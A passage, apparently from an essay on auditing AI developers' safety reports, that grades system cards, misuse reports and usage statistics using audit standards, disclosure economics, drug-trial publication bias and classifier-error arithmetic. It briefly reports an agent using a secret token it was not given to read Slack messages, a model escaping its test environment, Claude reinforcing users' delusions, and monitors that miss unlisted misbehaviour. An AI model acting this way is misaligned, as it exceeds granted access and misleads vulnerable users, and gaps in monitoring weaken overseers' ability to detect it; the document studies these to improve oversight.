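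Wirecard also published its own summary of KPMG's findings, *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020). In it, the company claimed that the revenues from its partner business "have been verified" in the sense of an ordinary audit, and it listed balance confirmations from partners and trustees among the documents KPMG had received. But Banking Day's *KPMG stymied in Wirecard investigation* quotes KPMG as writing that, for its forensic work, nobody had been able to provide account statements and bank confirmations for the trust accounts. The two statements may be compatible, since a forensic investigation sets a higher standard than an annual audit, but someone who read only Wirecard's summary would have missed the most important finding. For the same reason, readers of a system card should look for the outside reviewer's own report whenever there is one.

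Auditors of AI developers can seek confirmations too. The victim of an attack can confirm dates and methods, and a customer can confirm how a model behaved in the customer's own software. The auditor should find the contact details independently and ask an open question, such as "What access to your systems did you detect in July?" If the question starts with the developer's version of events, the other party may agree without checking.

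Confirmations can also help establish that something does not exist. Financial auditors ask a company's customers whether they have a "side agreement", a private arrangement that changes the terms of a sale. An AI auditor could ask an outside tester whether its contract let the developer edit or withhold results, and whether it dropped any tests at the developer's request. The PCAOB standard requires auditors to consider how restrictions or disclaimers attached to evidence affect its reliability, so a tester's answer of "we can't discuss that" is a reason to lower the grade.

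### Grades for five kinds of published evidence

The table applies these rules to the kinds of evidence developers publish most often. An auditor could rely on "strong" evidence with little further work. "Moderate" evidence needs support from another source, and "weak" evidence rests mostly on the developer's word. The grades are judgements, and another auditor might move some of them by a step.

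| Published item | As evidence of the fact reported | As evidence about the whole population | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card result, such as OpenAI's 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks | Moderate | Weak | OpenAI ran the test and its own monitor raised the flags. It published both counts, so readers can recalculate the rate, but they can't rerun the tasks or see what the monitor missed. |
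| Misuse case, such as the espionage campaign through hotel WiFi | Moderate, or strong where Microsoft's account covers the same attacks | None | Microsoft is a knowledgeable source outside Anthropic. Anthropic picked the case because it was notable, so it can't represent the others. |
| Usage percentage, such as a share of conversations about health given without counts | Weak | Weak | The developer's program sorted the conversations, and nobody outside can recalculate the result. A described random sample and a measured error rate would raise both grades to moderate. |
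| Quoted transcript | Moderate | None | The words come from a record made at the time, but readers have an extract from a copy, and the developer decided where it begins and ends. A user's own copy of the conversation would raise the first grade. |
| Attestation, such as OpenAI's "universal monitoring" | Weak | Weak | It is a written representation. It needs support from records of which runs the monitor covered and when. |

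Two entries in the third column are "none" because of how the developer chose the items. Financial auditors often select large or suspicious transactions to examine, but the PCAOB does not let them project the results onto the transactions they didn't examine. A developer's selection of striking cases is even less useful, because the auditor doesn't know what the developer was looking for.

Several pieces of moderate evidence can together make a strong case if they come from different sources. Under ISA 500, consistent evidence from different sources ordinarily gives more assurance than the same items considered separately. A system card, a risk report and a blog post that all take a number from one internal database count as one source. When sources disagree, the auditor must investigate further to find out why. According to AUASB, the revision of the related standard on responding to risk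 would also bar auditors from favouring evidence that agrees with the company or excluding evidence that contradicts it.

### Can auditors work without accounting rules for AI?

One objection is that financial auditors judge a company's accounts against detailed rules, and AI behaviour has no such rules. Accounting rules determine, for example, when a sale counts as revenue. Kalkar and colleagues note that the criteria for assessing AI systems are not yet fully established or consistent between American states and the federal government. Two honest developers could study identical transcripts and report different numbers of "serious" incidents, and an auditor would have no agreed basis for calling either count wrong.

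Rules of evidence don't depend on accounting rules. An auditor can sensibly ask whether an agent's log, like a cash book, is original, whether its keeper had a reason to alter it and whether it is complete. Auditors already work outside financial accounts. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* is a general standard for assurance on other subjects, and the IAASB's *2025 Handbook of International Quality Management, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance* includes a separate standard for sustainability reports.

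This answers the objection as it applies to the grades. Everyone agreed on what it meant to have money in a bank, so EY's problem with the €1.9 billion did not come from a dispute over accounting rules. Similarly, an auditor can find that a developer's list of incidents is incomplete without having a theory of alignment.

The objection is stronger when the auditor has to reach a verdict, because that requires a standard to judge the facts against. A restated claim can provide one, but only for the developer that agreed to it. If one developer's claim counts every unauthorised login and another's counts only those that caused damage, an auditor could confirm both figures and still be unable to tell a customer which model is safer.

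## Allowing for the selection of published cases

Although the developer chooses which cases to publish, a genuine case still proves that something happened at least once, and usually gives some idea of how. OpenAI's account of Astra using a secret token to read Slack messages shows customers that Astra may use credentials nobody offered it, and that an agent can reach tokens stored in a service's settings. A customer can move its own tokens the same day, which would be sensible whether Astra does this once in a hundred tasks or once in a million.

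Published cases also set a minimum for the number of incidents and the severity of the worst one. If a developer describes two incidents, it had at least two, and its worst was at least as bad as the worse of those described.

Readers can't tell from a published case how common such events are, whether it is typical, or whether worse ones exist. Suppose one developer had 12 incidents in a year in which an agent misused a password, and another had 5,000. If each published ten, their reports could be identical. Selection also affects the explanations, because an incident is easier to write up when staff have found its cause. After reading ten well-explained failures, people may overestimate how well the developer understands the rest.

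### What keeps cases out of a report

Developers can only publish incidents that have been found, and monitors mostly find what they were instructed to look for. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 monitor, for example, did much worse on a kind of misbehaviour missing from its instructions. Weak detection makes failures look rarer than they are, and uneven detection distorts the mix of published cases. A company with a good detector for cyberattacks and none for flattery will publish cases of cyberattacks but not of flattery. A better monitor also raises the count of incidents even if the model hasn't changed, so an auditor should ask when the monitor changed before interpreting a trend.

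People who look in other places can find problems that earlier checks missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

Authors then choose which of their cases to publish. They tend to prefer vivid ones, which makes the average incident look worse than it is. They also prefer resolved ones. Anthropic's September misuse report covers operations that the company disrupted, so a disruption rate calculated from it would be 100%, however many operations the company had missed.

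Lawyers have reason to hold back a case that identifies a customer, bears on a lawsuit or reads as an admission of fault. Such cases often involve harm to someone outside the company, so legal review probably makes the published cases look less harmful as a group. Review may also remove the names and dates that would let a reader check a case. These effects are inferred from what lawyers are paid to do, and their size is unknown.

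Concern for reputation also usually leads developers to under-report failures, because evidence of weak safeguards is embarrassing. But a developer may also over-report them. A model that breaks out of its test environment is clearly capable, which may impress customers and investors, and a long list of disrupted criminals is good publicity for a security team. Anthropic's risk report earned praise from thezvi for its candour, and a company might publish many small failures to earn similar praise at little risk to its reputation.

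The law can also encourage over-reporting. Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer unsure whether an event qualifies may report it to be safe. Counts can also be too high because a sensitive monitor raises false alarms, or because staff label a minor event as serious.

When the direction of the selection bias is unclear, an auditor can ask what the developer stood to lose by publishing a case. A case that lost the developer a customer or prompted an inquiry is better evidence of candour than one that made the model look clever.

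### When silence is bad news

Economists have studied what a reader should conclude when an informed party says nothing. The classic results are in Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In Milgrom's account, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product.

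Suppose many developers have each tested a model and received a safety score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. A developer may publish its true score or say nothing, but it can't lie. If readers assume that silent developers are average, at 0.5, every developer with a higher score will publish it. Readers then realise that the silent developers all scored below 0.5, and lower their estimate to 0.25. Now developers with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 gain by publishing too. This continues until only a developer with the lowest possible score has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. Through it, sceptical readers learn nearly every score without compelling anyone to disclose.

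Unravelling, in which developers disclose even poor results because readers would assume that silence hides worse ones, depends on strong assumptions. Readers must be able to trust what a developer publishes, disclosure must have little downside for the developer, and readers must know that the developer has the information. The second assumption often fails for AI developers, because publishing some results would help attackers or competitors.

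Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, examined the third condition in 1985. In his model, a manager may have no information and cannot prove it. Readers can't tell an uninformed manager from one hiding bad news, so managers with bad news can stay silent.

The same invented scores show how much this protects developers. Suppose there is a chance p that a developer never ran the test. Readers give every silent developer the same estimate, t, and developers with scores below t stay silent. That estimate has to equal the average score of everyone who is silent, both those who didn't test (average 0.5) and those who are hiding a score (average t/2):

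t = [p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × t × t/2] ÷ [p + (1 − p) × t]

The solution is t = √p ÷ (1 + √p). If p is one in four, t is one third, so developers with scores below a third stay silent, but only half of the silent developers are hiding a score. If p is one in a hundred, only scores below about 0.09 stay hidden. Even a small doubt about whether the developer looked therefore stops unravelling before it reaches the worst results.

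The same doubt applies to witnesses. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* discusses the American official Alberto Gonzales, whose motives as a witness remain unclear years later. It mainly argues that a listener often has to judge both the facts and how much the speaker knows about them.

An omission is most informative to an auditor when the developer is unlikely to have overlooked the test. If a developer published a result for its previous model but left the same test out of the new system card, it probably either has the new result or decided not to run the test, and the auditor should ask which. A developer that has never mentioned a test may simply not have thought of it.

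An auditor can also reduce the doubt by asking whether a result exists before asking what it is. A written answer of "we did not run this test" commits the developer to a claim that a former employee could later contradict, so the developer can no longer leave the question open. If the developer answers "we can't comment", the auditor should lower their estimate.

Pressure to disclose can make selection worse. Charnock and colleagues note that it could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, because they might then have to disclose what they found. In Dye's model, this raises p, the probability that a company has no findings to disclose. As more companies avoid looking, those that looked and found something bad can hide it more easily.

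### How the best of nine misleads

Unravelling also requires that the developer can publish as much as it likes, but often it shows only a few examples. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) analyses a sender who privately sees k results and must show the reader exactly n of them. If the sender always wants the reader to think better of the product, it shows the n highest results.

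Suppose a developer has nine independent scores for a model, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. A score picked at random would average 0.5. The highest is below some value x only if all nine are, which has probability x⁹, so the highest score averages 0.9. In general, the best of k such scores averages k ÷ (k + 1). The developer could therefore publish a single true score of 0.9 for a model whose average score is 0.5.

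A reader who knows about the selection can correct for it. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and some unknown maximum, and the developer publishes one score of 0.9. If the developer picked it at random, the best estimate of the model's average is 0.9. The estimate falls to 0.6 if it was the best of three scores, and to 0.5 if it was the best of nine. The most useful question about a published example is therefore often how many the developer chose from.

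Di Tillio and colleagues find that a reader can learn more from a selected result than from a random one, depending on how results vary around the true value. If the variation follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best of several results varies less from one batch to the next than a single result does. For the best of nine, the standard deviation is about 0.60 times that of a single result. If the variation follows an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail of high values, the best of nine varies about 1.24 times as much as a single result, so the reader learns less from it.

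They apply this to exams in which candidates choose their questions. In the French *agrégation*, a competition for teaching posts, candidates draw two subjects and pick one. If performance varies in the right way, an examiner who knows this rule learns more from the chosen subject than from a random one.

The same reasoning gives a partial defence of curated reports. Reading takes time, and Di Tillio and colleagues show that a reader can sometimes do better by committing to look at one selected result than by receiving everything, if the sender can gather results easily and the variation in results has a suitable shape. A journalist with an afternoon might prefer to read the worst of 500 incidents rather than all 500, provided it really is the worst and there were 500.

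Developers' reports rarely meet these conditions. They usually don't disclose how many results an example was chosen from, and readers don't know how those results are distributed. The cases may be neither the best nor the worst, because developers also choose them for vividness or privacy. Showing only results beyond a cut-off, another form of selection, harms the reader even when results follow the bell curve. A developer that publishes only the tests its model passed does something similar.

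Selection can also make an effect appear where none exists. Researchers often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) gives the chance of finding at least one significant result among N independent results when there is no real effect as 1 − (1 − 0.05)^N. A developer that tried a useless safeguard on nine independent sets of tasks would therefore have a 37% chance of finding at least one set on which it appeared to work.

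### Bounding a rate when most interactions went unreviewed

If the developer gives the share of interactions it reviewed, a reader can calculate how high or low the overall failure rate could be. Suppose it reviewed 40% of interactions and 2% of those failed. The reviewed failures make up 0.4 × 2% = 0.8% of all interactions. Assuming the reviewers judged correctly, the overall rate must lie between 0.8%, if none of the unreviewed 60% failed, and 60.8%, if all of them did.

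The range is wide because the calculation assumes nothing about the interactions that nobody reviewed. Reviewing more of them narrows it. If the developer had reviewed 90% of interactions and found the same failure rate, the limits would be 1.8% and 11.8%. A reader can also narrow the range by making an assumption about the unreviewed interactions. For example, if they failed at most three times as often as the reviewed ones, their failure rate was at most 6%, and the overall rate was at most 0.8% + 0.6 × 6% = 4.4%.

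The multiplier of three needs a justification. If the developer reviewed the interactions that its monitor found most suspicious, the rest probably failed less often, and even a multiplier of one may be too high. The overall rate would then be at most 2%. If it reviewed whatever was easiest to read, the long agent runs it skipped may have failed much more often. When nobody can defend a particular multiplier, an auditor can calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. For the overall rate to exceed 10%, the unreviewed interactions would have to fail nearly eight times as often as the reviewed ones, and the developer and the auditor can discuss whether that is plausible.

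Reviewer errors change both limits. If reviewers recognised only half of the failures they saw, the true failure rate among reviewed interactions was 4%. This raises the lower limit to 1.6% and, with the multiplier of three, the upper limit to 8.8%. Reviewing a random sample of the unreviewed interactions would replace the multiplier with a measurement.

The same calculation applies to the tasks that OpenAI could not reconstruct for its simulation with Astra. If these were a tenth of the total, and the monitor flagged 0.063% of the rest as serious, the share of all tasks that would have triggered a serious flag could be from about 0.06% to 10.06%. The upper limit is very unlikely, but ruling it out requires some information about the missing tasks.

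### What medicine learned when it could see the hidden cases

Readers of curated reports can seldom check how much selection affected what the reports show. Medical researchers have been able to check this for drug trials, because American drug companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug, specify their methods in advance, and later report the results. Researchers can therefore use the FDA's files to find results that never reached the journals.

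*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compares the FDA's judgements of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with the published versions. Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews and searched for a journal article on each trial. Where they found none, they asked the manufacturer, by certified letter if necessary.

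| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. The overall effect size, which measures how much better patients did on the drug than on a placebo, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The published effect size was larger for each of the 12 drugs, by between 11% and 69%.

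The drugs still beat the placebo in the FDA's data, so selection had exaggerated the size of a real effect. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had rejected them.

The 11 trials published as positive show that the bounds can be wrong. A reader who knew of 74 trials and found 51 articles, 48 of them reporting success, would put the true share of successes between 65% and 96%, depending on whether the 23 missing trials all failed or all succeeded. The real figure, 51%, is outside that range because the bounds allow for missing cases but not for published cases with a misleading description. All 11 articles highlighted a favourable result that was not the trial's main measure. Nine left out the disappointing main result, and two gave it less prominence.

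Reports can also distort results in milder ways. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers a larger set of 105 antidepressant trials, of which 52 were negative or questionable. Journals published 25 of these, 10 of them as positive. Five of the other 15 had abstracts claiming that the treatment worked. Anyone who reads only the summary of a system card risks being misled in the same way.

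Registration seems to have helped. Journal editors began requiring trials to register in 2005, and a 2007 American law required companies to register many trials publicly and post the results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, with 13,747 patients. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 others, 7 (47%) appeared accurately, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Journals inflated the effect size by 0.05, half as much as before. The inflation disappeared when the analysis included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

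This is encouraging but limited evidence. The study covered only four drugs, and one of them, vilazodone, accounted for five of the six unpublished trials. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have caused much of it anyway. Enforcement was weak, and they report that the government had left more than $5 billion in fines under the law uncollected.

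Other fields of medicine have similar problems. *Reporting bias in medical research* lists examples involving about 50 treatments for 40 conditions. These examples were themselves selected, so they show that the bias is widespread but not what share of treatments it affects.

There is also evidence on how often harms go unreported. Doctors in many countries can report suspected side effects to a national or regional system, usually voluntarily. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, collected 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the reporting systems. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had not been reported. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the figure was still 85%.

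An auditor should not use such a rate to correct a count of AI incidents. If 94% of events go unreported, each report represents about 17 events, but the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, or between about 6 and 50 events per report. A multiplier borrowed from medicine could be wrong by a factor of eight or more, even for drugs. The auditor should instead ask the developer to search a sample intensively and compare the results with the cases it had flagged. A second list that the developer didn't make would also allow a rough estimate of what both lists missed.

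The doctors in these studies generally had much less reason to hide side effects than a manufacturer would. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review which found that doctors' and other health workers' knowledge and attitudes were strongly related to under-reporting. A developer's staff could miss most incidents for similar reasons, without wanting to conceal them.

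AI auditors have no public equivalent of the FDA's files. They can make a poor substitute by listing the tests that a developer reported in earlier system cards or committed to in its safety policies, then looking for each one in the newest card. This finds tests that are missing from the newest card, but not tests that the developer never announced.

### Does a written record keep developers honest?

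Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have "only weak incentives to mislead in their reports". SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage risks, including those from internal use. Charnock and colleagues think this gives regulators and others a written record to use if a developer's safety claims later turn out to be incomplete, inaccurate or misleading. If they are right, auditors can worry less about selection.

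Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies over an error rate the company had advertised gives developers some reason to report accurately. Developers also know that employees leave and may talk.

But a record deters a company only if someone is likely to find the discrepancy. Suppose a misleading report is worth $10 million to a developer and the chance of discovery is 5%. The penalty, including damage to its reputation, would have to exceed $200 million to make the deception unprofitable on average. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders find it hard to verify a report without access to internal models, and that a developer could understate its risks if no one can check. They point to METR's recent assessment of internal risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Reviews like this raise the chance of discovery,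 but only for what the reviewers can examine.

The antidepressant trials are a harder test of the argument, because the drug companies had already given the FDA a fuller record than AI developers give the public. Anyone who compared an article with the FDA's review could have seen where they differed. Yet 11 articles contradicted the FDA, and Turner and colleagues published their comparison more than 20 years after the first of the drugs went on sale. For eight of the drugs, they relied on paper copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. In their 2022 paper they write that companies could once report trials this way "without fear of detection". Reporting improved after researchers, courts and legislators began to pay attention, which suggests that a record deters misreporting when people read it.

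The argument also fits false statements better than omissions. A company that worries about a regulator quoting its words can protect itself by making sure every sentence is true, or by writing fewer and vaguer sentences. It would be hard to hold OpenAI to the words "very low", for example. Leaving out an incident is safer still unless a law requires the developer to report it. The prospect of being held to a written record may therefore make published cases more accurate but their selection worse.

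An auditor can give some credit to specific statements that someone could later disprove, but little to the absence of bad news. The auditor can also ask the developer to state in writing how it selected the cases, for example "These are the three most severe of the 41 incidents we confirmed between March and August." A developer that signs this commits to a total and a ranking, and a leaked log or a former employee could contradict either. If it will sign only "these are three examples", the auditor should assume that the developer may have found worse.

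## Checking statistics computed from private conversations

Developers also publish statistics, which can avoid the bias of hand-picked cases. For example, a random sample of a million conversations includes dull ones as well as vivid ones. But hardly anyone reads those conversations, even inside the company. Programs sort and count them, so an auditor relying on the resulting percentages needs to know how the programs work, which conversations they missed and how often they were wrong.

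### How Clio turns conversations into percentages

The best-documented method is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude and now calls Anthropic Insights. The *Clio* paper (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) includes the system's prompts, most of its settings and its test results. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz chose Clio for their independent privacy test in *CLIOPATRA* (2026) because other developers had not documented their systems well enough.

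Clio begins with a random sample of stored conversations. Anthropic has drawn this sample either by picking conversations at random or by picking Claude's individual replies at random and keeping the conversations they came from. Picking replies favours long conversations because they contain more replies. If 90 of every 100 conversations have 2 replies and the other 10 have 40, the long conversations are 10% of the total but contain 400 of the 580 replies, so they would make up about 69% of a small sample of replies. Anything that happens only in long conversations would then look about seven times as common as it is. Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations to measure overall use and replies to compare languages, so figures from the two analyses aren't directly comparable.

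Next, a small model reads each conversation and writes a summary of at most two sentences, leaving out names, places and other identifying details. If a man in Leeds asks for help with a letter to his landlord about the mould in his daughter's bedroom, the summary might be "The user asked for help writing a complaint about housing conditions." The model can also answer a fixed question about each conversation, such as how worrying it is on a scale of 1 to 5.

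Clio then converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are similar. Anthropic chooses how many groups to make and keeps the count secret, because abusers could use it to work out how much they can do before their activity forms a group of its own.

Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. For each remaining group, a larger model reads 50 summaries from the group and, for contrast, 50 from just outside it, then writes a title and a short description. Another model removes any description that reveals private information. Clio also sorts the groups into broader categories. Analysts, and eventually the public, see only titles, descriptions and percentages.

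The minimum group size protects users, but it removes rare behaviour from the results. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Anthropic's safety staff run Clio without the minimum sizes or the final privacy filter, so the company can see groups that its published figures omit. An auditor can ask what share of conversations fell into the omitted groups. Cost is a weak reason to refuse to rerun an analysis, since Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

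### What Clio's tests show

Anthropic's reviewers read 200 conversations and compared each with its summary. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the 100 conversations drawn at random and 98% of the 100 flagged by safety filters. Because the random sample was so small, the true accuracy behind the 93% figure could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The main failures were in long conversations about several subjects, where the summary left out some requests and usually kept the more harmful ones. This could make harmful subjects look slightly more common than they are.

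Tamkin and colleagues also had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, and 84% of a similar set on harmful topics. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy partly to overlapping topics and partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material.

An accuracy of 94% is good enough for common topics but may not be for rare ones. Suppose a topic accounts for 0.1% of conversations, and the 6% that Clio misplaces are spread evenly over the other topics. Clio would correctly place 0.094% of all conversations under the rare topic and wrongly add about 0.32%, so the published share would be 0.41%, about four times the true share. Real errors probably cluster among similar topics, so a given topic's distortion could be much smaller or larger. Artificial conversations may also be tidier than real ones.

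The privacy tests matter to auditors because they affect how much detail a developer is willing to publish. Anthropic's automated check found private information in about 10% of raw conversations, 1.5% of summaries and none of the final descriptions. But Annamalai and colleagues recovered medical details from artificial chats by attacking a local copy of Clio. In August 2026 Anthropic began a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies on Claude usage data, and the testers it hired could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues think those testers considered too few kinds of attackers. If Anthropic responds by publishing broader groups, that will protect users better but make the figures less useful to auditors.

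### What three other studies count and leave out

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that three subjects account for nearly 80% of conversations, which Gizmodo lists as practical guidance, seeking information and writing. According to Harvard, the study covers about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Harvard economist David Deming wrote it with a team from OpenAI. Software removed identifying details, and no one on the research team saw users' messages. Deming explains in his newsletter, forklightning, that GPT-5 classified the messages by subject, purpose and other features.

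The study covers only consumer accounts. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* adds that the study leaves out people under 18 and anyone who wasn't logged in. These exclusions affect one of the study's most surprising results, reported by National Review, that only 4.2% of messages were about computer programming. Suppose business accounts sent a tenth of all messages and 30% of those were about programming. The share across all accounts would then be 0.9 × 4.2% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 6.8%. Without assumptions about the missing accounts, an auditor can only calculate worst-case bounds, as with unreviewed interactions.

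OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI says these initial estimates may change materially. It doesn't publish the sample size, dates or error rates behind them.

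In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead someone to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that don't fit their values. They sampled about 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out those with little relevance, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe". Opus rated the risk of distorting the user's beliefs as severe in 0.076% of all the conversations (about 1 in 1,300), for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. About 1 in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user.

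| Study | What it leaves out | How that could move the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Business customers, and groups below a minimum size | Work probably looks rarer than it is across all customers, and rare uses disappear |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Business and education accounts, under-18s and logged-out users | Programming and schoolwork probably look rarer |
| OpenAI | It names no exclusions | Unknown. If deleted chats are missing and people in distress delete more of them, the rates are too low |
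| Sharma and colleagues | Business customers, conversations that the screening model rejected, and whatever users did afterwards | The rates of actual harm are probably too low |

United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* notes another limit of the ChatGPT study, which reports results only for groups of at least 100 users. This threshold hardly affects a total such as the 4.2%, but it could remove small countries or occupations from a breakdown.

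Comparing results over time is also harder when a company no longer stores old chats. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether the risks had grown since late 2024, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period. So they used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. The share with moderate or severe risks rose sharply around June 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed or whether different people had started leaving ratings.

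### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier, here a model that decides whether a conversation belongs in a category, can miss true cases or flag other conversations by mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations it correctly does not flag. When the behaviour is rare, specificity usually matters more, because even a tiny error rate across a huge number of ordinary conversations produces many false flags.

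OpenAI compares its crisis estimates to medical tests, which can produce mostly false positives when a disease is rare. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, about 100 people in a million have it. A test with 99.9% sensitivity and specificity would find nearly all of them but also flag about 1,000 healthy people, so only about one positive result in eleven would be right.

Suppose a classifier flags 1,500 conversations in a million, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.9%. If T is the number of true cases, the classifier flags 60% of them and 0.1% of everything else:

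0.6 × T + 0.001 × (1,000,000 − T) = 1,500

This gives T = 500 ÷ 0.599, or about 835 true cases. About 500 of the flags are correct, about 1,000 are false alarms, and the classifier misses the other 334 true cases. A small change in specificity would change this estimate a lot.

| Specificity | False alarms per million | Estimated true cases per million |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | About 500 | About 1,670 |
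| 99.9% | About 1,000 | About 835 |
| 99.85% | About 1,500 | 0 |

With a specificity of 99.8%, the formula gives a negative number of cases, so the assumed specificity is too low for this sample. A developer that publishes only the 1,500 flags therefore tells readers very little about how common the behaviour is. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users is also 1,500 per million, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it has corrected that figure for false alarms.

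Measuring specificity directly takes a lot of reading. To be 95% confident that it is above 99.95%, reviewers would need to check about 6,000 harmless conversations and find no false flags. Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations is easier. If reviewers read 300 of the 1,500 and confirm 100, about a third of the flags are right, which implies about 500 true cases among the 1,500. Dividing by the 60% sensitivity gives about 830 true cases in total, with a range of roughly 700 to 970 due to sampling error. The earlier calculation for GPT-5's deceptive reasoning used the same method.

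Sensitivity is harder to measure because the missed cases are scattered among the conversations the classifier didn't flag. In this example, about one in 3,000 of those conversations is a missed case, so a reviewer could read for weeks and find very few. A developer can search more efficiently by reading conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold, or by running a second, much less strict classifier and reading the additional conversations it flags.

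A single sensitivity figure may also hide large differences between topics. When Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, they found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material. The classifiers also flagged only 31% of a group of conversations about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Those conversations may not all have broken the rules, but a classifier tested mainly on blunt requests in English could look much better than it is.

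The disempowerment study shows why the size of a validation set matters. A rate of 0.076% across about 1.5 million conversations means that Opus rated about 1,140 of them as a severe risk to the user's beliefs. Opus rated 110,233 conversations, so these cases could all be errors if it wrongly gave that rating to about 1% of them. Sharma and colleagues compared its ratings with one person's on 50 conversations, which is too few to rule out a 1% error rate. Opus and the person agreed exactly on 74% of 350 ratings.

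However, Opus was within one level of the human rating 96% of the time, so most of the conversations it wrongly called severe were probably moderate. The evidence that Claude sometimes reinforces delusions is therefore stronger than the evidence for how often it does. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating their results as high-precision estimates. Their 95% intervals, such as 0.045% to 0.052% for users who actually adopted false beliefs, account for sampling error but not classifier error.

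The screening model adds another error. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, it rejected about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on some measure. If it rejected the same share of severe cases in the main sample, the rate should be about 0.086% instead of 0.076%. This correction is small, but it depends on Opus's ratings being correct, and conversations that users rate may differ from the rest.

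As with monitors of agents, changing a classifier can raise or lower a published rate even if the conversations stay the same. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its classifier sometimes underestimated the severity of content that it should have blocked, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. OpenAI also warns that its future crisis figures may not be comparable with those from 2025. A developer can solve this by running the old and new classifiers on the same sample and publishing both results.

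### Messages, conversations, users and weeks

OpenAI published each of its crisis estimates in two ways.

| What the conversations indicate | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

A journalist could truthfully write that one message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thinking, or that one user in 670 (0.15%) does in a given week. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, which would make that 0.15% at least 1.2 million people. OpenAI calls such conversations "extremely rare", which fairly describes the message rate but could mislead a health official who has to plan for the number of people.

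The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. If OpenAI had used the broader definition for users, their share would probably be above 0.15%.

Readers also can't add the three user figures, since some people, as OpenAI notes, appear in more than one category. The share of users in at least one category is between 0.15% (complete overlap) and 0.37% (no overlap).

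The percentage also depends on the length of the period. Suppose the same 800 million people used ChatGPT every week for a year. If the 0.15% were the same people every week, the yearly figure would also be 0.15%. If they were different people every week, it would be 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing a monthly figure computed in the same way.

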